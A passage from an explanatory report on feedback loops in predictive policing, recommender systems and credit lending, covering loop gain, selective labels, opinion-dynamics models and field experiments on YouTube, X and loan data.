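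A department could settle the question for itself using its past forecasts, the places and times of its patrols, and a record of whether each incident was discovered by an officer or reported by a resident. Officers in the Los Angeles trial already logged the minutes they spent in each box from the computers in their cars.

The department would then have to leave some of the top-ranked boxes, chosen at random, unpatrolled each day. Comparing discovered incidents in the patrolled and skipped boxes would show how many extra records each hour of patrol creates. Running the forecast with and without those records would show how many hours of future patrol each one attracts. Multiplying these two rates gives the loop gain. If ten extra hours of patrol produce two extra records, and those records later draw three more hours, the gain is 0.3 and the effect dies out. If they draw eleven more hours,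 the gain is 1.1 and the effect grows.

Even a gain below 1 can leave a lasting error, so the department would also need an outside measure of crime to compare with its records. Victim surveys can provide one. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) notes that hospital and ambulance records can help for violence. Auditing police records alone is cheaper but less informative. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern of recorded crime with that of similar areas. A mismatch identifies an area worth investigating, but it doesn't show how much crime is missing from the records or why.

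### Use in 2026

Police interest in such tools has outlasted the criticism. A survey that Isaac cites found that in 2016 more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces were using a predictive system or actively considering one. In August 2026, Jorgensen and colleagues counted hotspot forecasting among the most popular uses of AI in policing and described growing political pressure on forces to adopt AI on a large scale. They also wrote that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have not shown that the tools prevent crime. The Los Angeles trial reported that crime fell 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

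It is hard to establish how many police forces use hotspot software, at least in the UK. The government has a standard for publishing details of public-sector algorithms, but police forces do not have to follow it, and only two records of police algorithms had appeared by 2025. The EU's AI Act classes a range of policing applications as prohibited or high-risk, but critics say its exceptions for law enforcement are broad.

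Jorgensen and colleagues asked 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to judge 13 uses of AI, with racial bias as the main concern. All three groups that judged hotspot mapping put it in the middle category, for use only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The groups rejected individual risk scores outright. The checks would presumably include one for feedback, which requires the data described above.

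### No sensor where no officer goes

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the researchers behind the urn model, explained to Motherboard the problem with borrowing a method from seismology to predict crime. In earthquake models, he said, "you have seismographs everywhere". They record an earthquake whether or not anyone expected it there. Crimes that only officers discover are recorded only where police patrol, and the department sends patrols each day to the places with the highest recent counts.

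In control terms, the department fails the observability condition, like the employer with the faulty hiring model. It gets no feedback from districts where no officers go, and its feedback from other districts is distorted because the number of crimes discovered depends partly on how many officers were sent. Ensign and colleagues' repair corrects the distortion but cannot supply the missing feedback. Residents' reports do supply it because, like fixed sensors, they cover districts that officers don't visit, but crimes are more likely to be reported in some districts than in others.

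City governments and the public were supposed to act as an outer loop, overseeing the police and catching problems of this kind, but the feedback to them failed too. The Markup filed more than 100 requests for public records, and most agencies refused to give it any data. Journalists obtained the predictions only because PredPol had left them on an unsecured server. In 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders calculated that in Indianapolis the software would have subjected Latino residents to two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The company's chief executive told The Markup that it had not changed the algorithm in response, because the alternative would give less protection to the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company also had not given the study to the police departments that were its customers.

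## Do recommender systems amplify the interests they measure?

A recommender system gets clicks only on items it has shown, much as a police department discovers crimes only where it patrols. A video may also change what its viewer wants to watch next, an effect that the urn model of policing left out. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, a model loop and an individual loop run at the same time. Critics of YouTube, Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) fear that the two loops together turn mild interests into extreme ones.

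### What a click measures

A click depends on what the user wants and on what the site displayed. Suppose someone likes cooking and chess equally and clicks on one in five videos about either. A site that shows 90 cooking videos and 10 chess videos will record about 18 clicks on cooking and 2 on chess. If it only counts clicks, it will rate cooking nine times as interesting and show even more of it. Dividing clicks by showings removes this error, since the rate is 20% for both topics. But a click rate still depends on where an item appeared on the page and what appeared beside it, and a topic the site never showed has no click rate.

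Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, could separate the effect of recommendations from that of viewers' preferences because they built their own video site. After each political video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. Some people got a balanced set, with two videos on each side of the issue. Others got a slanted set, in which three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. The slanted set raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Random choice would have produced a shift of about 12 points. Participants watched only 4 to 5 points more of their own side than random choice would give. They could only partly tell a video's slant from its thumbnail, which probably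 weakened the effect of their preferences. Even so, a site that treated these clicks as a measure of preferences alone would have largely been measuring the effect of its own recommendations.

A site can also record interest that a user doesn't have. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) gave volunteers a browser extension that played news videos in a background tab. YouTube treated these as videos the person had watched. News rose from 7.9% of the volunteers' recommendations in the week before the videos began playing to 16.4% in the two weeks while they played. In a preparatory test with automated accounts, playing one news video multiplied the share of news recommendations by 1.27, and playing 20 multiplied it by 2.9.

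Even an accurate record of attention may be a poor guide to what people value. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes a model by Kleinberg and others in which a platform wants to benefit its users but can measure only their engagement (clicks, comments and time spent). In the model, users benefit very little when the platform uses engagement as a stand-in for benefit. Yu and colleagues compare such a platform to one that serves ice cream for breakfast because people want it.

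### A model in which interest runs away

The best-known mathematical version of the amplification claim comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, write μₜ for a user's interest in an item after t showings, positive if the user likes it and negative if not. In their simplest model, each showing changes the interest as follows:

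μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here b is a constant push, the same at every showing, and 1 + k is the loop gain. After t showings the interest is

μₜ = (μ₀ + b/k)(1 + k)ᵗ − b/k

With no constant push, the sign of k determines whether interest grows or fades in the long run. At k = 0.01, interest doubles in about 70 showings and grows a thousandfold in about 700. At k = −0.01, it halves in about 69. A constant push b moves the tipping point from zero to −b/k. If k is 0.01 and b is −0.005, the tipping point is 0.5, so an interest that starts at 0.6 keeps growing, while one that starts at 0.4 shrinks and eventually turns into dislike.

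Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. They measure the distance across all items as

‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √Σ(μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))²

where the sum runs over the items a. Degeneracy is weak if this distance is certain to pass every bound at some time, even if it later comes back. It is strong if the distance tends to infinity. Weak degeneracy is a very low bar, because a random walk with no feedback in it also passes every bound eventually. Strong degeneracy is closer to runaway. Nobody's interest is literally infinite, but the results carry over to a scale with two ends, on which a strongly degenerate interest approaches one of the ends.

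If k is positive, interest in any item that the site keeps showing will degenerate, whatever algorithm chose the item. This happens even if items are chosen at random, but much later. The recommender controls how often each item appears, and therefore how fast interest in it changes.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the most accurate recommender causes the fastest degeneration. If a site measures a user's current interests exactly and always shows the top items, those items get the most clicks, and the user's interest in them grows further. Their argument depends on the "surfacing assumption" that the items in which interest grows fastest eventually reach the top of the list.

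One simulation of this effect had 100 items and one user, who saw five items at each of 5,000 steps. A click raised the user's interest in an item by a small amount that varied by item, and a showing without a click lowered it by the same amount. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. A perfectly accurate recommender changed the user's interests faster than two standard learning algorithms did. A recommender that ranked items by how fast interest in them could grow changed interests much faster still.

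Small random errors made the accurate recommender amplify interests faster. Without them, it kept showing the five items the user had liked best at the start and never showed others in which interest would have grown faster. Larger errors slowed the amplification. In this model, predicting what a user could come to like is therefore even more dangerous than measuring exactly what the user likes now.

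The simulation also contains a balancing loop that Jiang and colleagues overlook. They drew each item's step at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Interest grows without limit only when the step is positive, although they state that it must do so for every item. When the step is negative, the user usually clicks on a liked item and then likes it a little less, so interest drifts back towards zero. People do get bored of things, and the model gives no reason to expect boredom to be rarer than growing enthusiasm. The model also has a single user and unrelated items, and its k is assumed rather than fitted to data.

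### Models in which beliefs pull back

Control theorists have written models in which something holds opinions in place. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, describe one reader and a news site that offers articles for or against something. The reader's opinion o lies between −1 and 1, and each article's position p is either −1 or 1. After every article, the opinion becomes

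oₜ₊₁ = αo₀ + βoₜ + γpₜ

The weights α, β and γ, which add up to 1, set the influence of the reader's original opinion, current opinion and latest article, respectively. An article's headline has this influence whether or not the reader clicks on it. The probability of a click is (1 + op)/2, so it is highest when reader and article agree. In most of the simulations, 95% of the articles the site offers are from whichever side has had the higher click rate, and the rest are from the other side.

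The original opinion never stops pulling, so there is no runaway. Take a reader who starts mildly in favour, at 0.30, with α and γ at 0.15 and β at 0.70. The formulas of Rossi and colleagues then give these long-run averages:

| What the site mostly offers | Reader's opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally, at random | 0.15 | 50% |
| Articles in favour | 0.60 | 77% |
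| Articles against | −0.30 | 64% |

In the last row, a few chance clicks at the beginning can lead the site to offer mostly articles against, and the reader's opinion then follows. When the site occasionally tests an article in favour, it gets fewer clicks, which reinforces the site's mistake. In the earlier hiring example, an employer could escape lock-in by trying a few of the graduates it had wrongly rejected. A few trials would not be enough here, because the site's choices have changed the reader. The site also gets fewer clicks than it would if it had offered mostly articles in favour.

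This model has only one reader, but people also influence one another. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, add a network of users who do so. They treat the recommender as one more member of the network, whose opinion u is the position of the item it recommends:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Λx₀

The list x holds everyone's opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A describes how much users influence each other, B how much the recommender influences each user, and Λ how attached each user is to their original opinion. Everyone gets the same recommendation, as with a television channel, and engagement is highest when the recommendation matches their opinions.

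Opinions in this model always settle within the range that the users started with, so the recommender cannot make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person already there. Individuals can still move a long way. In simulated networks of 20 users with few connections, the average opinion moved by 0.5% compared with a network without a recommender, but the largest shift was above 90%. (These are percentages of the opinion the user would otherwise have had, so a small move from near zero counts as a large one.)

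One example has five moderate users and one extremist who never changes his mind and to whom nobody listens. The recommender can't move the extremist, so the easiest way to please all six with one item is to move the other five towards him. The recommendations thus let him influence people who don't listen to him. A recommender that forecast how opinions would respond scored 57% lower in the long run on a measure of mismatch between recommendations and opinions than one that matched the current average opinion, and it moved opinions 25% further on average. The example depends on everyone getting the same item, and a personalised feed could show the extremist something different.

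Mariano and Frasca allow for a personalised feed. In July 2026 they published *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, in which neighbours, inner beliefs, opinions on related topics and individual recommendations all pull on each opinion. The platform earns a reward for engagement and pays penalties for outcomes such as polarisation. Suppose that every user and topic has the same weights, and leave aside a small penalty for mismatched recommendations. Let g be the weight on engagement, p the penalty on polarisation, d the penalty on moving opinions away from where they would settle without recommendations, and e the penalty on strong recommendations. The problem is then well behaved if

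4(p + d)e > g²

If the platform doubles the weight on engagement, it must therefore make the penalties on opinions four times as heavy to stay safe by this test. If it fails the test, the mathematically optimal policy may let opinions grow without limit, or there may be no optimal policy.

Mariano and Frasca assume that opinions are stable without a recommender, and in their equations opinions would also settle under any fixed set of recommendations. The instability requires recommendations that become more extreme as users do, and the model puts no limit on how extreme they can get. A real site would eventually run out of more extreme material, though possibly only after its recommendations had gone well past what anyone wanted.

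| Model | What moves an opinion or interest | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Its own current level, at each showing | No limit if k is above 0 |
| Rossi and colleagues | Original opinion, current opinion and each article | Usually more extreme than at the start, but bounded |
| Sprenger and colleagues | Original opinions, other users and one shared recommendation | Within the range of the starting opinions |
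| Mariano and Frasca | Inner beliefs, other users, related topics and personal recommendations | Stable, or unlimited if engagement has too much weight |

The models reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about what pulls a person back. None of them bases the strength of that pull on measurements of real users. The models are useful for deciding what to measure, but we can't use them to determine whether YouTube radicalises people.

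### YouTube's half of the loop

Researchers can isolate a recommender's effect by replacing the viewer with a program. In a 2024 study of YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues created "counterfactual bots", automated accounts that first copied a real person's viewing history and then followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots show what the person might have watched by following only the recommendations.

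On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the people they had copied, according to *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* (The Brighter Side of News). Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, says in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) that a person who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. The researchers also measured how long YouTube takes to respond when a viewer's taste changes. After a bot with an extreme history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video became moderate within about 30 videos, but those on the homepage took longer.

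Liu and colleagues found something similar when they analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube recommended. The recommendations did not become steadily more extreme, and those that followed an extreme video were slightly more moderate than the video itself. Haroon and colleagues, however, found that recommendations became slightly more extreme along a chain.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube's algorithm pushes passive viewers towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because a bot has no opinions for a video to change. If earlier recommendations had helped form a person's taste for partisan videos, the comparison would count that taste as the person's own. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 after criticism, so experiments on the later version can't show what the earlier one did.

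### Does a slanted menu change opinions?

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments, with 8,883 people in total, to test the viewer's part in the loop. The first experiment was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos and chose four of them from the balanced or slanted menus described above. In the fourth, they watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

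The slanted menus changed what people watched, and in some groups how long they stayed, but had little effect on what they thought. The researchers measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were both in the third experiment, where the slanted menu made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Opinions on these issues can change, since whether moderates started with a liberal or a conservative video affected their attitudes by two to three times the smallest menu effect the experiments could reliably detect.

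These sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short for a feedback loop. Each participant repeated the cycle of choosing, watching and getting new recommendations at most four times. In Jiang and colleagues' model with k = 0.01, even five showings would increase an interest by only 5%. Liu and colleagues accept that their experiments can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small groups of vulnerable people.

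### Turning the feed on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. The change substantially altered the political content these users saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

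Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suspected that turning an algorithm off might not reveal what turning it on had done. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which meant that the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for one group of people and of turning it off for another. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

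| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

The shift of 0.12 is small but clear (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. A small sample does not explain the lack of an effect in the other direction, since about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment.

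X's algorithm gave more prominence to conservative posts for everybody, so this result does not show that it amplified each user's own leaning. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share was 9.3% in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, it was 54.2% and 52.4%. Views appear to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, which suggests that people accept what they already partly agree with. But a steady push in one direction can produce all of these results without a feedback loop. In the equation of Jiang and colleagues, such a push would change b rather than k.

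Posts by political activists are a partial exception. For both Democrats and Republicans, the algorithm promoted activists from the user's own side more strongly, so the feed magnified an existing leaning, at least in what it displayed.

### Why turning it off may come too late

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts that people follow. The algorithmic feed shows posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, and some users then follow them. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users keep seeing them after turning the algorithm off. This would be hysteresis, because the effect outlasts its cause.

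The data support most of this account. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout, an increase of 60%. People who turned the algorithm off did not noticeably change the kinds of accounts they followed.

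However, no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. The experiment compared two groups who had already chosen different feeds and who may differ in other ways. The chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off, but people who change a default setting may also want more control, which the researchers couldn't measure. A direct test would be to give chronological users the algorithm for some weeks, return half of them to the chronological feed, and see whether their views moved back.

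The explanation would also fit the Meta study, whose participants had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment and kept the accounts they followed. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether also fit, since leaving removes both the followed accounts and the algorithm. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 reduced reported votes for Trump, although that effect did not reach the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

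### What seven weeks can miss

Even without hysteresis, an experiment of this length could miss a slow reinforcing loop. Suppose a feed doubles the distance between a user's opinion and the average opinion every year. After five years the distance would be 32 times as large, unless it reached a limit first, but after seven weeks it would have grown by only 10%. For someone who began half a standard deviation from the average, that is a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, less than half the shift that Gauthier and colleagues detected on X. The shifts would also partly cancel out in an average, because liberals would become more liberal and conservatives more conservative.

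People in such experiments have often used the platform for years, and random assignment gives both groups similar histories. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a few more weeks of the algorithm and excludes any earlier effect. If a feedback loop had already reached its limit before the experiment began, the results would look the same as if there were no loop.

None of this is evidence that a slow runaway loop exists, because a loop with a gain below 1 would also produce small effects in a short experiment, and those effects would stay small. Researchers need to measure the gain to tell the two apart.

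### Measuring both directions

Yu and colleagues came closest to doing so, in the experiment that played news videos in a background tab. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos during the study. The extension recorded a week of normal use, played the hidden news videos for two weeks, and then kept recording for another week.

The volunteers responded to the new recommendations by watching about one more news video per active day than the control group, so the false signal of interest became partly true. In the last week, after the hidden videos had stopped, news still made up 19% of recommendations and 8.7% of viewing, about twice its share of viewing at the start. A banner that reminded other volunteers of the benefits of news had no detectable effect.

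The researchers then estimated each half of the loop from day to day. When the share of news in a person's recommendations rose by 1%, the share in their viewing rose by 0.16%. When the share in their viewing rose by 1%, the share in their recommendations rose by 0.02%. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of 0.0032, so only about 0.3% of the original change would remain after one trip round the loop.

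That figure is probably too low for the long run, because it counts only effects from one day to the next, and the recommendations stayed high for at least a week. If one day's viewing kept raising recommendations at the same rate, and only that half of the loop had lasting effects, the gain would reach 1 after about 310 days. If both halves kept their full effect, it would reach 1 after 18 days. Effects usually fade, so neither case is likely, but the long-run gain can't be determined from the daily figures. It may also differ by subject, and news is not an obvious subject for obsessive viewing.

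The evidence supports the amplification claim mainly for attention. Recommendations change what people watch, YouTube treats what they watch as a sign of interest, and the effect can last after the original push has ended. There is much less evidence that this loop makes opinions more extreme. The extra news had no detectable effect on the volunteers' political participation, polarisation or support for democratic norms, and opinions on X shifted in the direction of the platform's slant. Runaway interest remains possible for some people and some subjects, but so far it has appeared more readily in mathematical models than in studies of users.

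## How do lending decisions affect the data used to judge borrowers?

A lender decides who gets a loan and on what terms, then uses the repayment records to judge new applicants. Its decisions can affect this data in three ways, which Pagan and colleagues classify as model, feature and outcome loops. In a model loop, applicants the lender refuses leave no repayment record. In a feature loop, borrowers repay or default, which changes the credit score that lenders see next time. In an outcome loop, the lender charges more to people it considers risky, and the higher payments may push some of them into default. The evidence is much stronger for some of these loops than for others.

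### Refused applicants leave no record

Researchers use the term selective labels for outcome data that exist only for the cases a decision allowed to proceed. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a police department still gets some reports from districts its officers don't visit.

Suppose 85% of the people in some group would repay a loan. A lender has made only 20 loans to the group, and 15 borrowers repaid, so it estimates the repayment rate at 75%. It requires at least 80%, so it stops lending to the group. It then gets no new repayment records from them, and its estimate stays at 75%. Even a careful lender can make this mistake, because with a true rate of 85%, 15 or fewer out of 20 borrowers will repay about 17% of the time.

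Suppose the lender approves 100 applicants from the group at random, and 85 repay. Its records now show 100 repaid loans out of 120, or 83%, so it starts lending to the group again. The trial may have made money despite the 15 defaults. A threshold of 80% makes sense if a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four, in which case the trial earned 85 units and lost 60. But the lender can't know this beforehand. If it trusts its estimate of 75%, it expects to earn 75 units and lose 100, a net loss of 25, so it has no reason to run the trial.

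An overestimate corrects itself because the lender keeps making loans and recording whether they are repaid. Suppose another group truly repays 75% of loans, but 17 of its first 20 borrowers happened to repay. The lender's estimate is 85%, so it keeps lending. After 100 more loans at the true rate, its records show 92 repaid out of 120, or 77%, and it stops. When an estimate is too low, the lender stops lending and gets no new data to correct it, which is lock-in rather than runaway feedback. If a lender judges many groups this way, the errors that last will mostly be underestimates.

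A lender may have no repayment data for the large majority of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lending platform. Of 390,644 applications, LendingClub rejected 337,277, or 86%. The other 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those, or 16%, ended in default. Based on repayment records alone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89% if everyone had received a loan. Neither extreme is plausible, but any narrower range depends on assumptions about the rejected applicants. Comparing them with borrowers is also difficult because LendingClub recorded credit scores differently for the two groups, and a borrower's loan may be smaller than the amount requested.

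### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Real lenders' models usually use many features of each applicant rather than one average per group, so they can extrapolate from accepted applicants to refused ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when this is reasonable. If the lender approved people using only the features in its data, accepted and refused applicants with the same features should be equally likely to repay, and a standard model such as logistic regression needs no correction. But staff sometimes overrule the model because of something outside the data, such as a court judgment. Refused applicants may then be worse risks than accepted ones with the same recorded features.

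Lenders can also fill the gap with guesses, which is called reject inference. One simple method scores refused applicants with the current model, labels each one as good or bad depending on whether the score passes a cutoff, and adds these labels to the training data. In the example above, if the cutoff were the lender's own 80%, every refused member of the group would enter the data as a defaulter. A hundred of them would lower the estimated repayment rate from 75% to 12.5%, making the locked-in error larger.

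Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In their example, every applicant would repay, and applicants differ in one feature, which has one value for 90% of them and another for 10%. If the model starts with even a slight preference for the rarer value, the lender accepts only applicants with that value. They all repay, and retraining strengthens the preference to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing the other 90%, although a model trained on everyone's outcomes would have accepted all applicants.

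The example is artificial because the model has only one adjustable number and cannot represent the fact that everybody repays. It proves that the worst case is possible even in a population that never changes, but not that real scoring models come close to it.

### Loans approved at random

Kozodoi and colleagues could check some of this against real outcomes, because their data from a micro-lender included a sample of loans approved at random. Such data are rare. The only earlier studies of reject inference they name as having similar data are those by Banasik, Crook and co-workers.

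The random sample showed that testing a model only on previously accepted customers overstates how well it will do on everyone who applies, because those customers are the ones earlier models rated as safest. Reject inference improved the models only modestly, even in a version designed to limit the spread of errors from guessed labels. Kozodoi and colleagues had more success changing how they evaluated a model. They repeatedly assigned possible outcomes to the refused applicants, based on prior knowledge of how often such people default, and measured the model's accuracy on accepted and refused applicants together. Using this measure to decide how many people to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

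This is good field evidence that missing records mislead lenders and cost them money, but weaker evidence of lock-in. To observe lock-in, researchers would have to follow a lender through several rounds of retraining and see whether it kept refusing a group that a random trial had shown to be creditworthy.

### Scores that change with each loan

Missing records leave an applicant's own situation unchanged, but a loan can change it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank whose loans raise or lower borrowers' credit scores. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in score is

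Δ = c₊p + c₋(1 − p)

Here c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋ the change after a default. In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, so the expected change is zero when p is two thirds. A bank that loses four units on a default for each unit it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at 80%. These two thresholds divide borrowers as follows:

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit |
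|---|---|---|
| 90% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 80% | +30 | 0 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 |

A bank that cares only about profit lends to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its loans raise borrowers' scores on average. It refuses people with chances between 67% and 80%, although loans would have raised their scores on average too. Below 67%, a loan can be expected to lose the bank money and lower the borrower's score.

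Lending more to a group can therefore lower its average score. For example, a group of 100 people might include 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 30 with a 70% chance and 50 with a 50% chance. Loans to the first 20 raise the group's average score by 10.5 points. If the next 30 also get loans, the total rise is 12.75 points. But if a rule requires the bank to lend to the same share of every group, and the bank meets it by lending to 90 people in this one, 40 of the loans go to people with a 50% chance, and the average ends up 2.25 points lower than before any loans were made. This outcome is most likely when the group is a small part of the bank's customers, because the bank then loses less by raising the small group's lending rate than by cutting everyone else's.

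Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black people in the data. Equal rates did not lower that average when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the bank then lent more cautiously. They also tested a rule called equal opportunity, which requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. This rule did not lower the average in either case.

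The harm depends on how accurately the bank estimates borrowers' ability to repay. Liu and colleagues also show that if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, fairness rules help the group in a wider range of cases. Missing records complicate this problem, because whether more lending would hurt a group depends on how many of its members would repay, and the bank may be able to learn that only by lending to them.

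### What happens over many loans

That model covers only one round of lending. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes how D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended it to many rounds. Over 100 simulated steps, a bank that followed the equal opportunity rule sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a bank that maximised profit. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans. Whether it was better off depends on whether credit scores or access to credit matters more.

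The simulation also showed that a bank can break the rule overall even if it follows it at every step. Suppose the bank approves 50% of the good borrowers in each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If one group has 20 good borrowers in the first year and 80 in the second, the bank approves 82 of the 100 over the two years. If the other group has 80 and then 20, the bank approves 58. A bank that checks its figures once a year would find no difference between the groups in either year.

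In this kind of model, one default can also have a lasting effect. A borrower must repay two loans to make up for it, but if the default puts them below the bank's threshold, the bank won't give them another loan to repay. Someone who defaulted because of an illness could still be shut out after recovering, which is an example of hysteresis. Real borrowers have other ways to rebuild a score, such as paying off a credit card they already have.

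Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a refused applicant may apply elsewhere, and that repeated credit checks lower the score. Liu and colleagues consider this effect small compared with that of a default. Refused people may also stop applying. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates a bank whose applicants can opt out, and finds trade-offs between accuracy, long-term fairness and keeping applicants. A test on fixed data would miss these trade-offs.

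Competition between lenders may help. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) simulated several lenders and found that good borrowers were more likely to get a loan than with one lender, and that the gap between groups was smaller. This is plausible if lenders make different mistakes, but competition would help much less if they all relied on the same score. Lending also looked fairer over time, as approval rates for good borrowers rose and the gap between groups shrank. But this was because repayments kept raising some borrowers' scores while defaults kept lowering others', and as the scores moved further apart, good borrowers became easier to identify.

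A bank doesn't control this loop alone, because a credit bureau decides how many points a borrower loses for defaulting. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) treats the bureau's scoring as a separate policy. It simulates a bureau that sets a minimum score of 600, and finds that the effect on the bank's profit depends on which fairness rule the bank follows. The bureau can lower the loop gain by penalising defaults less, but the bank decides who gets the next loan.

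### Could a fairer policy pay for itself?

Lending to someone just below the profit threshold costs a bank very little. A loan to a borrower with a 79% chance of repaying loses, on average, a twentieth of what the bank earns on a repaid loan. If the borrower repays, their score rises by 75 points and the next loan will probably be profitable. The bank can refuse the next application after a default.

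Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out when such loans pay off. They consider a bank that gives weight to both profit and the interests of the worst-off group, and that never lowers any group's approval rate for the sake of fairness. If accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the bank in the next round than refusing them would, there is a minimum weight the bank should give to fairness. Below that weight, the bank is making a mistake by its own standards, because a fairer policy would have served it at least as well once borrowers had responded. If the bank instead aims for equality between groups and may cut approvals in the better-off group, the same result also requires its gain on one group to outweigh its loss on the other.

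The bank can also gain because borrowers have become worse off. If it measures its losses by how often its predictions are wrong, its results improve when many people are certain to default, because those defaults are easy to predict. Improving results therefore don't prove that the bank's lending has helped anyone.

The theorem covers a single bank whose applicants return to it. In a competitive market, a rival could offer the next loan to a borrower whose score has just risen, and the bank that took the first risk would get nothing for it. Banks are therefore probably less willing to lend below the threshold than the theorem suggests they should be.

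### Does a default damage a borrower or reveal a bad risk?

All these results about changing scores come from simulations and proofs. Liu and colleagues used real scores and repayment rates, but they assumed the changes of 75 and 150 points, and the later simulations also assume how borrowers respond. She and colleagues run their simulation under many different assumptions to find out which ones matter most. That is a sensible way to decide what to measure, but researchers still need to measure how real borrowers respond and how their scores change.

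The most important assumption is that a change in someone's score changes their real chance of repaying. A default may instead show that the borrower was already a poor risk. The lower score would then correct the lender's earlier mistake, as the feedback loop is meant to do.

Researchers can use deleted records to distinguish the two explanations. In the United States, most defaults disappear from a person's credit report after seven years. If people get more credit after this deletion and repay as reliably as other borrowers with the same new score, the old record was holding them back without good reason. If they default more often than those borrowers, the record was a useful warning. Either result would be more informative than another simulation that assumes how scores change.

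### Interest rates that cause defaults

Many lenders accept risky applicants but charge them more. If high payments cause defaults, a pessimistic prediction can make itself come true. A simple calculation shows when this would get out of hand. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount on a default, and needs an overall return of 5%. If a share d of borrowers default, the interest rate r must satisfy

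(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1.05

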